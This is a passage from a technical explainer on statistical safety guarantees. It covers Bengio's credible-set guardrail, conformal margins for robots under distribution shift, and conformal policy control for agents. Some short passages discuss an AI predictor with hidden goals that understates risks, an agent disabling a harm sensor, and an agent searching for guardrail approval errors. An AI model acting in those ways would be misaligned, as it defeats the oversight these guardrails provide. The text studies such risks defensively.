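| A | 60% | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 0.5% | 29% |
| C | 10% | 4% | 10.5% |
| D | 4% | 30% | 4.04% |
| E | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For theory C, the combined posterior is 95%, and 10/95 is about 10.5%. This is above an α of 10%, so C is in the set with A and B, and the estimated risk is 4%. Lowering α to 4% adds theory D and raises the estimate to 30%.

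The average over all five theories is 1.8%. With α at 20%, only A and B remain, and the guardrail's estimate is 0.5%. The guardrail can therefore be less cautious than averaging, because a large α excludes unlikely theories that the average still gives some weight.

### The bound

The guardrail is safe if the true theory stays in the set. Misleading data can lower that theory's posterior probability, so Bengio and colleagues bound the chance that it falls far enough to drop the theory from the set.

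1. Let w be the current posterior of the true theory. For a possible next observation z, let p(z) be its probability under the true theory and m(z) its average probability over all theories. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is w × p(z)/m(z).
2. Consider the inverse of the posterior, which rises when the true theory loses credibility. After the observation it is m(z)/(w × p(z)). Observations really occur with probability p(z), so the expected value is

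   Σ p(z) × m(z)/(w × p(z)) = Σ m(z)/w ≤ 1/w.

The inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying her money by 20. By the same reasoning, known as Ville's inequality, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at most δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. If α is less than δ times the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's posterior always stays above α. The combined posterior in the test is never more than 1, so the true theory then stays in the set, and the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk.

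The result is that, if α < δ × (prior of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

p(a) ≤ highest probability of harm in the set,

at every step and for every action. As with robust chance constraints, searching through many actions therefore causes no selection effect. The theories can also describe changing conditions, so the bound covers distribution shift, provided that one of the theories describes the change correctly.

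The guardrail needs a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9 × 10^-5. With a million equally likely theories, it must be below 5 × 10^-8. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, and the true theory has a prior of 2^-100, α must be below about 4 × 10^-32. Making the list of theories more complete therefore makes it harder to exclude the bad ones.

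Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. In this case, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. After enough data, the probability of harm under this theory is at least the true probability. However, the proof applies once the true theory has the highest posterior, and nobody can observe when this happens. At that point, the most probable theory would give the right answer without extra caution.

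### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit, a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. At each of up to 25 steps, an agent chooses one of ten actions. Each action has some of ten possible features, and each feature is worth either one point or nothing. The reward is the action's total points plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows each action's features but not which ones are worth a point, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, theories.

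If a reward is too high, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average expected reward of the best action, about 4.1. The agent tends to choose actions with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes and at several risk limits. One averaged over theories, one used the set of credible theories, one used the simpler rule for independent data, and one used the true theory, which was not available to the others. An episode ended if the guardrail rejected all ten actions.

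The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions at strict limits but often allowed them at looser ones. With a very small α, the credible-set guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler rule was about as cautious as the credible-set guardrail with a very small α.

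A small α makes the guardrail very restrictive from the first step. With α at 4.9 × 10^-5, all 1,024 theories are still in the set, including the one on which every feature is valuable. On that theory, an action with three features has about a 13% chance of causing an explosion, while the average over theories is about 2%. Under a 10% limit, averaging permits actions with up to four features, or about 38% of all actions. The cautious guardrail permits only those with up to two, or about 5%. In about 57% of episodes, it permits none of the ten actions, so the episode ends before the agent can act.

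The agent also has little time to learn, because an episode has at most 25 steps. If a false theory is wrong about only one feature and the true theory already has nearly all the posterior probability, excluding the false theory requires odds of about 20,000 to 1 against it. Reaching those odds takes around 20 trials of actions with that feature.

With a larger α, the guardrail is less restrictive but loses its guarantee. For 1,024 equally likely theories, the bound guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.1%. In a separate test with random actions, the set's highest risk estimate was still above the true risk more often than the bound guaranteed. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The overestimates came mainly from less dangerous actions, where they did less to prevent explosions.

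The experiment is nevertheless a hard test for the cautious guardrail, because the researchers drew the true theory from the same uniform prior that the agent used, so the averaged risks were calibrated across episodes. Many of the explosions at loose limits happened because the limits permitted such risky actions. Even the guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions at a 10% limit, since 25 steps at 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one. A worst-case rule should help most when the prior is wrong, which the experiment did not test.

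### Theories that evidence cannot remove

More data would eventually exclude most of the false theories in the bandit, but some theories can survive any amount of data. For example, a false theory might match the true one except in predicting that a command nobody has ever run would destroy the company's records. Both theories give the same probability to everything observed so far, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. With α at 4.9 × 10^-5, the false theory can stay in the set even if it is 20,000 times less probable than the true one. The guardrail then blocks the command permanently, so nobody can learn through the agent that the command is harmless.

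Bengio and colleagues list this over-caution as an open problem and suggest a human mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. If the mentor runs the command and no harm follows, the false theory loses credibility. This transfers the risk to a person who may have better reasons to think the command is safe, but it would be slow for an agent that constantly meets new situations.

The same persistence can be useful if an agent might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose "harm" means that someone has been hurt under one theory, and that a sensor has recorded an injury under another. The theories agree as long as the sensor works. An estimator that uses only the more probable theory might rate disabling the sensor as safe. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the set until the sensor first fails. If tampering also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block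 the first attempt.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound applies only if the true theory has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with a system that observes the equivalent of fair coin tosses but considers only theories in which the coin is biased. Suppose that one theory gives heads a probability of 60% and the other 40%. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each extra tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 between heads and tails would be unremarkable, but it makes one theory about 4 × 10^17 times as probable as the other. Which theory is more probable also keeps changing as the tosses continue. If heads means harm, the set will at times contain only the 40% theory, and the guardrail will underestimate the true risk of 50% even though that theory looks almost certain.

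For independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. This may not help much with rare harms, because a theory can predict ordinary events very well and be badly wrong about disasters. Nor can any real list of theories be expected to include a complete and correct theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, but leave this to future work.

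The guardrail also needs the posterior. A computer can easily calculate it for 1,024 theories, but a real system would have to approximate it with a neural network or by sampling. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set of credible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. If the true theory has a posterior of 4.9 × 10^-5, a sample of 1,000 theories drawn from the posterior has a 95% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of including it takes about 61,000 samples. With a cut-off of 4 × 10^-32, sampling would almost never find a theory near the cut-off, so the system would need some way to search directly for dangerous theories that are still credible.

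Approximation also brings back the selection effect, because the bound covers every action only when the guardrail computes the posterior exactly. Suppose a learned guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 versions of a dangerous action, and its errors are independent. An agent that tries 5,000 versions has a 99.3% chance of finding one that passes. An agent trained to get its actions approved might find such errors much faster. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility but do not offer a solution.

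### Follow-up work on the guardrail

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop a system called Scientist AI, which would make predictions without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that rejects another AI's action if the probability of harm crosses a limit. The guardrail can also reject questions about situations that are too improbable, because a tiny error can then change the answer completely. The probability of harm in a situation is the probability that the situation and the harm both occur, divided by the probability of the situation. If the situation has a probability of one in a billion, an error of one in a billion in the probability that both occur can move the answer from 0% to 100%.

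In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a different test from the 2024 guardrail. They return to a single probability of harm, p, averaged over theories. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount compared with withholding it.

This test can give very different results from a limit on the risk itself. Raising the probability of harm from 10% to 20% increases the log-odds by 0.81, while raising it from one in a million to one in 10,000 increases them by 4.6. With a trigger of 1, the system would allow the first increase and block the second. The test also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency.

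The committee argument against averaging still applies to this version. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend a conservative trigger to allow for estimation errors, but no theorem in their paper shows that the averaged risk is at least the true risk. Their theorem addresses the danger that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals, which systematically understates risks to bring about some harmful outcome. They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the exact posterior overall. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

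C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 answers for each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. A single flaw in a predictor could cause all 10,000 errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, but they acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

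The theorem also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, which are the main reason for using a worst-case theory. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, states the same limit and adds that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

Small risks can also accumulate here. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases add up, the odds grow 148-fold, and a risk of 0.01% becomes about 1.5%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore treat safety over a whole deployment as a separate assumption and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

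Other researchers build sets of probabilities without a prior. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes networks that output a lower and an upper probability for each category, and methods that take the range of predictions from several models. Another method keeps every model whose likelihood, the probability it gives to the data, is at least a certain fraction of the best model's. After a run of harmless trials, a fraction of 5% gives the same upper probability as the rule of three. According to the paper, researchers have rarely tested whether such sets improve decisions, and have instead used indirect measures such as how well the sets detect unfamiliar inputs.

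LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing commercial models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In September 2026 it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, partly to pay for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero's research page still describes guardrails for AI agents as something it expects Scientist AI to provide.

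## Robots among moving people: conformal prediction and changed surroundings

A guardrail built from rival theories protects only if they include the true one. A robot that moves among people can sometimes do without such theories, because it can soon compare its predictions with where people actually went. Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a busy square. A learned model predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and the robot has to plan a path that keeps the probability of a collision at or below ε. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to set a safety margin, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

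### Split conformal prediction

The designers train the prediction model on some of their recordings and keep the others for calibration. They then proceed as follows.

1. They run the finished model on n held-out cases. Each case is a whole encounter with pedestrians, from start to finish.
2. For each case they record one error, the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions of any pedestrian at any moment.
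3. They sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the k-th smallest error as the margin, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the margin is infinite.

With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, there is at most a 5% chance that any pedestrian in a new encounter strays more than 0.8 metres from the prediction.

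This follows from exchangeability. Put the new encounter's error together with the 99 old ones. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It can exceed the 95th smallest old error only if it ranks 96th or higher, which is true of five ranks out of 100. In general,

Pr(new error > margin) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The argument also applies outside robotics. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) use it to decide when software can stop searching for a better solution.

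The margin is valid even if the prediction model is bad, but it will be wider because a bad model makes larger errors. The method needs held-out data to set the margin, because a model usually makes smaller errors on the recordings it learned from, and those errors are not exchangeable with errors on new recordings.

Counting each encounter as one case also matters. A camera may record 1,000 positions of one pedestrian, but these are too closely related to count as 1,000 separate encounters. Taking the greatest error also lets a single margin protect every pedestrian at every moment. With a 5% limit, that margin needs at least 19 cases. If the designers instead set separate margins for three pedestrians at 20 moments and divided the 5% limit equally among them, each of the 60 margins would have a limit of 0.083% and need at least 1,199 cases.

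A single margin would be too cautious for the near future, where predictions are more accurate. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) therefore divide each prediction error by a scale for that pedestrian and moment, then take the largest. Multiplying the result by the same scales gives small margins for the next moment and larger ones for later moments.

### From the margin to the plan

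In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) built these margins into model predictive control, in which the robot plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, looks again and replans. Each plan must be safe no matter where the pedestrians are within the margin around their predicted positions.

If the robot has to stay 0.5 metres away from people and the margin is 0.8 metres, it plans to stay 1.3 metres away from every predicted position. As long as no prediction is off by more than 0.8 metres, the real distance is at least 0.5 metres. A pedestrian who strays more than 0.8 metres from the predicted position may be walking away from the robot, so the probability of a collision is often well below ε.

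The proof assumes that the robot can find such a path at every step. In a crowd, the margins may overlap and leave no path. The designers then need a fallback such as stopping, although somebody can still walk into a stationary robot. The calibration also assumes that people walk as they did in the recordings, which may be false if they react to the robot's new behaviour.

Robots also mispredict their own motion. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, apply the same idea to a robot among fixed obstacles. They plan with an approximate model of the robot, carry out the plans on the real system and record how far the robot strays from the predicted path. They use the conformal margin from 100 such planning problems to decide how much to enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal region. Any planner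 can then solve the resulting problem as if the model were exact.

Natraj and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that drove 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted, and on a simulated drone with a learned model and random disturbances. With no margin, the drone reached its goal safely about 55% of the time. With a margin set to limit failures to 10%, every plan the planner returned succeeded. Tighter limits left less free space, so the planner found plans for fewer problems.

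The theory applies less exactly in practice than these results suggest. It defines the error for each problem as the greatest deviation over every control sequence that would work in the model, but Natraj and colleagues tried ten sequences per problem, so they may have missed larger deviations.

The guarantee also limits the failure rate across all planning problems, including those for which the planner finds no plan. If ε is 10% and the planner returns a plan for half of the problems, all the failures could be in that half, so 20% of the returned plans could fail. This form of the selection effect did not appear in the experiments, where the returned plans succeeded more often than the target required.

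### An average over situations

Natraj and colleagues stress that their probability applies to a problem drawn at random and isn't guaranteed for any particular one. The delivery robot's error rate is also an average, and it can hide dangerous encounters just as a calibrated risk estimator can hide dangerous actions. If 95% of the robot's encounters involve only adults, who leave the margin 1% of the time, and 5% involve children at play, who leave it 80% of the time, the overall rate is 4.95%. This satisfies a 5% limit, but when the robot meets a group of children, its margin will probably be too small.

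No method can repair this completely. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that an exact guarantee for every individual input is generally unattainable without assumptions about the distribution. Designers can calibrate separately for recognisable groups, such as encounters with and without children, but each group then needs enough cases of its own, and the guarantee still holds only on average within the group.

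### The minimum number of calibration cases

The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that the designers might have collected. Once they have recorded their 99 cases, the margin is fixed, and the true probability that a new error exceeds it may be above or below 5%. If the errors are continuous, this probability is above 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets, as calculated from the binomial distribution.

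Long and colleagues measured this effect with an image classifier. They drew 1,000 calibration sets of 1,000 images each and aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of new cases stay within the margin. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave at least 90% coverage.

A stricter version uses a somewhat larger past error, so that the limit holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets. It can go no higher than the largest past error, which is too small only if all n errors lie below the true margin. The rule of three therefore applies, and the designers need about 3/ε cases.

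| Risk limit ε | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence in the set collected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer cases than the minimum in the table, the margin is infinite and the robot may not move near anyone. If a designer instead used the largest of 99 recorded errors as the margin, a new error would exceed it with a probability of up to 1%, which is ten times a limit of 0.1%.

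When data are plentiful, the stricter version adds little to the margin. In a test on recordings of real traffic, Long and colleagues predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later, using 1,000 calibration cases and a limit of 10%. The stricter version increased the average margin from 24.0 to 24.8 metres and raised the share of calibration sets that met the limit from 55% to 89%.

These margins are wider than most roads because the very crude predictor assumed that each vehicle would keep its speed and direction. A margin of about one metre was enough for predictions half a second ahead. A robot that replans often can rely mainly on such short predictions, but only a better predictor can make the long ones useful.

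### When the surroundings change

Exchangeability fails if new encounters differ systematically from the recorded ones. This affects coverage only if the prediction errors change, which may not be obvious from the surroundings. When Long and colleagues calibrated their vehicle margin in Boston and compared the errors with those in Singapore, the 90th percentile was almost the same, 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. When they calibrated on vehicles driving straight ahead and tested on turning ones, coverage fell to 66.9% against a target of 90%.

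Risk estimates can also lose their calibration in systems that steer from camera images. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studies models that predict future images and then estimate the probability that a vehicle will stay on the track. Small errors build up from one predicted image to the next until the images no longer resemble the training data, and the estimates can then become miscalibrated. Changes in weather or lighting can have the same effect.

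Mao and colleagues use unlabelled new images to adapt the part of the system that judges safety, and report that it stays accurate under changed conditions. But unlabelled images do not show whether a vehicle left the track, so they cannot be used to confirm that the new probabilities are calibrated. Repairs with a guarantee need further information about the change, and three kinds are common.

### Reweighting past cases

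The simplest change is one in which the robot meets a different mix of situations, but people in each situation move as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that weighting the old cases restores the guarantee. The weight of a case is

w(x) = (probability of situation x now) / (probability of situation x during calibration).

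Suppose 900 of the robot's 1,000 calibration encounters involved only adults and 100 involved children. A new school opens, and children now appear in half of all encounters. Each adults-only calibration encounter then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each one with children gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

Suppose a one-metre margin was too small in 2% of the adult cases and 20% of the cases with children. It then failed in 38 of the 1,000 encounters, or 3.8%, which is within a 5% limit. With the new mix it will fail 11% of the time. The weighted method widens the margin until the cases in which it would have been too small, plus the new encounter, carry at most 5% of the total weight.

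With reweighting, a low limit requires more cases. If the next encounter involves children, its weight is 5 out of a total of 1,005, or 0.5%. The margin is therefore infinite for any limit below 0.5%, although 1,000 unweighted cases were enough for a limit of 0.1%.

The guarantee also requires correct weights. A designer can count encounters with children fairly easily, but estimating how much more common a particular camera image has become is much harder. If the old recordings contain no children, reweighting cannot make up for the missing data. Reweighting also does not help if the same people begin to move differently, for example because the pavement is icy.

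### Adjusting the limit after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid having to describe the change. The robot sets its margin with a working limit εₜ, which it adjusts after each encounter. If missₜ is 1 when a pedestrian leaves the margin and 0 otherwise, then

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ).

The number γ sets how fast the working limit adjusts. With ε at 5% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the limit by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next margin. An encounter without a miss raises the limit by 0.05 points, so 19 such encounters cancel one miss.

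The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes over T encounters:

share of misses = ε + (ε₁ − ε_{T+1})/(γT).

The working limit can't fall below −γ. Once it is zero or less, the margin is infinite, so no further miss can occur and the limit begins to rise. The share of misses is therefore at most

ε + (ε₁ + γ)/(γT).

If the working limit starts at 5%, this is 11% after 100 encounters and 5.6% after 1,000. The result holds whatever the pedestrians do, even if they try to defeat the robot.

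This guarantee requires no assumptions, but it allows all the misses to come at the worst time. Suppose pedestrians are so predictable in dry weather that the robot completes 950 encounters without a miss. Its working limit rises from 5% to 52.5%, which shrinks its margin. If it then snows and the next 50 encounters are all misses, the overall share of misses is exactly 5%. Banks had a similar problem before the financial crisis, when calm markets lowered their estimates of risk. Rahaman and colleagues likewise object that an average over time does not ensure safety at each point.

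Another problem with very low limits is that a single miss can make the margin infinite. If ε is 0.1% and γ is still 0.01, one miss lowers the working limit from 0.1% to about −0.9%, and the margin then stays infinite for about 900 encounters. A smaller γ shortens this period but makes the robot slower to respond to real changes.

The method learns from prediction errors, most of which need not involve a collision, so it has a practical advantage over waiting for accidents. The robot can observe these errors as long as it can see where people went.

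### Margins for a bounded shift

If designers can say how large the change might be, they can allow for it in the margin beforehand. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift with two numbers, η and ρ. Every error may grow by up to η, and a share ρ of the errors may change by any amount. This description combines the ∞-Wasserstein and total-variation distances from the power-grid case.

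As in that case, the share ρ leaves only ε − ρ for all the other errors. The designers therefore take roughly the (1 − ε + ρ) quantile of the past errors, with a small correction for sample size, and add η to it.

Suppose they have 1,000 cases and a limit of 5%, and expect η to be at most 0.3 metres and ρ at most 2%. The ordinary method uses the 951st smallest error, while the robust one uses about the 972nd and adds 0.3 metres.

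One pair of numbers may have to cover quiet mornings, rush hours and snowstorms, and the resulting margin can be too wide for all but the worst of these conditions.

### Synthetic errors for the present conditions

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the margin small by measuring the present conditions. They assume the change depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. Before deployment, they train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the prediction errors typical of each condition. The robot then works in four steps.

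1. It measures the present condition.
2. It generates several hundred synthetic prediction errors for that condition.
3. It computes a conformal margin from them, and enlarges the margin to allow for differences between the synthetic and real errors.
4. It plans with this margin, takes one step and plans again.

They tested the method on a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. The ten test environments differed in how far to the side the obstacles' destinations were. They trained the diffusion model on only five of these environments. The vehicle identified its environment from the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short period at the start.

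Rahaman and colleagues compared four planners, each with a limit of 10%. The first used the method of Lindemann and colleagues, with calibration data from a single fixed environment. The second used synthetic errors for the measured condition but did not enlarge the margin. The third enlarged it by a distance estimated from test data, and the fourth by a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error.

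When the vehicle planned once and followed that plan to the end, the first planner often violated the safety constraint. The second also had violations, so synthetic data for the right condition were not enough by themselves. Both robust planners met the 90% target for keeping obstacles inside their margins and had almost no collisions in any of the ten environments.

Replanning at every step greatly reduced collisions for the first two planners, even in environments where their margins failed too often. A vehicle can correct for a bad prediction if it replans in time. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that a margin is valid, and the vehicle may be less protected than it seems when something happens too quickly to replan.

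The experiment tests fairly mild extrapolation. Four of the five new environments lay between the diffusion model's training environments, and the fifth was just beyond the mild end of their range. In all five, sideways speed was a good indicator of what had changed. If pedestrians began to stop suddenly without moving sideways more, the vehicle would generate errors for the wrong condition.

Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the remaining shift without some prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few real recordings made under the same condition or, if there are none, under the most similar conditions available. Synthetic errors do not get around the minimum calibration size either. A computer can easily generate 999 of them, but the set will probably not contain an error that happens once in 1,000 encounters if the diffusion model has never learned to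 produce it.

Planning could also be too slow. It took about 0.04 seconds per step without synthetic errors and less than 0.5 seconds with 500 to 1,000 of them. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but their simulation moved in steps of 0.125 seconds, so planning with that many errors could take longer than a step.

### Conformal and Wasserstein margins compared

Long and colleagues compared two ways of widening a safety margin. Conformal methods set the margin at a larger past error, while Wasserstein methods keep the original error and add a fixed distance to it. When conditions stay the same, the conformal correction needs no knowledge of the error distribution. The Wasserstein radius they analyse is guaranteed to be large enough only if designers know a lower limit on the probability density of the errors, which they rarely do. In practice, designers tune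 the radius and lose the guarantee.

Wasserstein margins are finite for any number of calibration cases, but this may be of little use. If errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guaranteed radius for 95% confidence with only one calibration case is 1.36, which is more than the whole range.

Long and colleagues tested the methods under changed conditions. They calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 clean photographs, then gave it photographs corrupted by random noise, motion blur or fog, each at five levels of severity. The classifier chose among 1,000 labels and returned a set that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

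With noisy images, the coverage of the unadjusted method fell from 87% at the mildest noise level to 50% at the most severe. The robust methods did better, but all weakened as the noise increased. The conformal method designed to work for 90% of calibration sets did so only at the two mildest levels. A Wasserstein method tolerated the most noise, partly because it often returned all 1,000 labels, the classifier's equivalent of an infinite margin.

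The table compares results for the mildest motion blur with those for the vehicle test, in which calibration used straight driving and the new cases were turns. The target was 90% coverage in both.

| Method | Coverage, blurred images | Median number of labels | Coverage, turning vehicles | Margin for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted conformal | 87.4% | 1.8 | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| Robust conformal, average guarantee | 90.7% | 2.5 | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
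| Robust conformal, 90% confidence | 96.0% | 6.8 | 96.9% | 36.7 m |
| Robust Wasserstein | 96.7% | 10.7 | 94.1% | 33.1 m |

The method with the average guarantee met the target on average, but it did so for only 75% of individual calibration sets in the image test and 66% in the vehicle test. The conformal method with 90% confidence met the target for every set in both tests, but its label sets and margins were larger.

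The Wasserstein method gave a smaller margin than that conformal method for vehicles but returned every label in 34% of the image trials. Unlike a distance in metres, the classifier's error score cannot exceed 1, so adding a fixed amount to the threshold can easily push it above 1 and include every label.

Long and colleagues chose the allowance for shift in the image tests so that the average-guarantee method would reach 90% at the mildest level of corruption. Its success at that level therefore shows little about whether designers could have chosen the right allowance in advance. The failures at higher levels are more informative because they show what happens when the change exceeds the allowance. A robot's designers must also choose an allowance before the first snowfall. Long and colleagues leave open how to estimate it from data and include the error of that estimate in the guarantee.

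## Agents that change their own behaviour: conformal policy control

Changing a robot's behaviour can make old calibration data as misleading as snow can, though designers decide when to make that change. An agent's policy gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. Designers can measure the risk of a policy that the agent has already used. Under a new policy, the agent takes different actions and may encounter different situations, so the measured risk no longer applies. This change in actions and situations is called a policy-induced shift.

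### A policy that passes on old data

Suppose a software agent tidies a company's servers under a 1% limit. It can archive an old file, which causes harm 0.1% of the time, or delete it, which causes harm 10% of the time. The old policy archives 99% of the files, so its risk is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%.

The designers then train a new policy that deletes half the files to free more space. It passes if they judge it by the harm rate in the old records, but its true risk is about 5%.

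Importance weighting can reveal the problem because the designers know how often each policy takes each action. Each record's weight is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. An archived file gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51, and a deleted file gets 0.5/0.01, or 50. If the records contain 990 archived files and 10 deleted ones, with one harm from archiving and one from deletion, the weighted harm rate is (0.51 + 50)/1,000, or about 5%, and the new policy fails.

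That result depends on only ten deletions. There is a 35% chance that none of them caused harm. In that case, the weighted rate would be at most a fraction of a percent, and the new policy would probably pass. Picking the most ambitious of many passing policies would also bring back the selection effect.

### Calibrating how far the policy may change

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make this choice part of the calibration. They start with an old policy π₀ whose risk the designers accept and a new policy π that performs better but may be unsafe. Between the two lies a range of compromises:

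π_β(a) ∝ min(π(a), β × π₀(a)).

The likelihood-ratio threshold, β, caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the old policy's probability. The symbol ∝ means that the designers then rescale the capped probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the compromises are as follows.

| β | Share of files deleted | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 1% (old policy) | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.5% |
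| 5 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 50% (new policy) | 5.05% |

The rescaling can make an action more than β times as likely as before. With β = 5, the agent deletes files about nine times as often as it did before.

The designers don't know the true risks, so they choose β from the old policy's data.

1. They start with the smallest β, which reproduces the old policy.
2. They weight each old case by the probability of its action under π_β divided by its probability under π₀.
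3. They add an imaginary new case that causes harm and give it the largest weight that any action could have.
4. If the weighted harm rate is within ε, they raise β and repeat. They stop at the first failure and use the last β that passed.

If wᵢ is the weight of case i, and lᵢ is 1 if it caused harm and 0 if not, the test is

(Σ wᵢlᵢ + w_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ ε.

With one harmful deletion in the records, β stops at about 2.4. The agent then deletes 4.5% of the files, and its true risk is 0.55%. Suppose instead that one archived file had caused harm but none of the ten deletions had. Ordinary weighting would then give the new policy an estimated risk of 0.05%, low enough for approval. Including the imaginary harm would stop β at about 5, where the true risk is about 1%.

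The agent runs the compromise by proposing actions from the new policy and rejecting some at random, drawing again after each rejection. At a β of 2.4, it accepts every proposal to archive and about 5% of proposals to delete. The designers can change the limit later without retraining either policy.

The limit applies to the policy's overall risk, so the agent may still occasionally take very risky actions. Each deletion has a 10% risk whatever β is. A guardrail that applied the 1% limit to each action would block every deletion.

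### The guarantee and its assumptions

The search over β does not bring back the selection effect. Someone who saw the old cases and the new one together, without knowing which was new, would have no way to favour the old cases when choosing β. Each case's weight is the probability that it is the new one, so the risk for the new case is at most ε whenever the weighted harm rate is.

The real designers cannot see the new case, so they assume the worst about it. This makes their β at least as cautious as the one chosen by someone who could see everything. But a smaller β is not always safer, and the chosen β also depends on which cases happen to be in the records. Prinster and colleagues therefore prove a slightly weaker bound:

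expected loss ≤ ε + max(ε, B − ε) × s.

B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if each action either causes harm or does not. Instability, s, is the average relative change in β when one case replaces another in the calibration data. With a 1% limit and an s of 1%, the bound is about 2%. In the example, one harmful deletion changes β from about 5 to 2.4. Few cases are harmful deletions, so the average change is much smaller, but s must still be tiny for the bound to support a strict limit.

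The proof assumes that the old policy's true risk is at most ε, and that every action possible under one policy is possible under the others. The designers must be able to compute each policy's action probabilities, which they can do for a language model. They don't need a model of when actions cause harm, but the chance that a given action causes harm in a given situation must not change.

A strict limit also requires a lot of old data. If the compromise makes some action ten times as likely as before, the imaginary harm alone exceeds a 1% limit if there are fewer than about 990 old cases. A 0.01% limit would require about 100,000 cases, even if none of them caused harm.

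### Tests with questions, measurements and molecules

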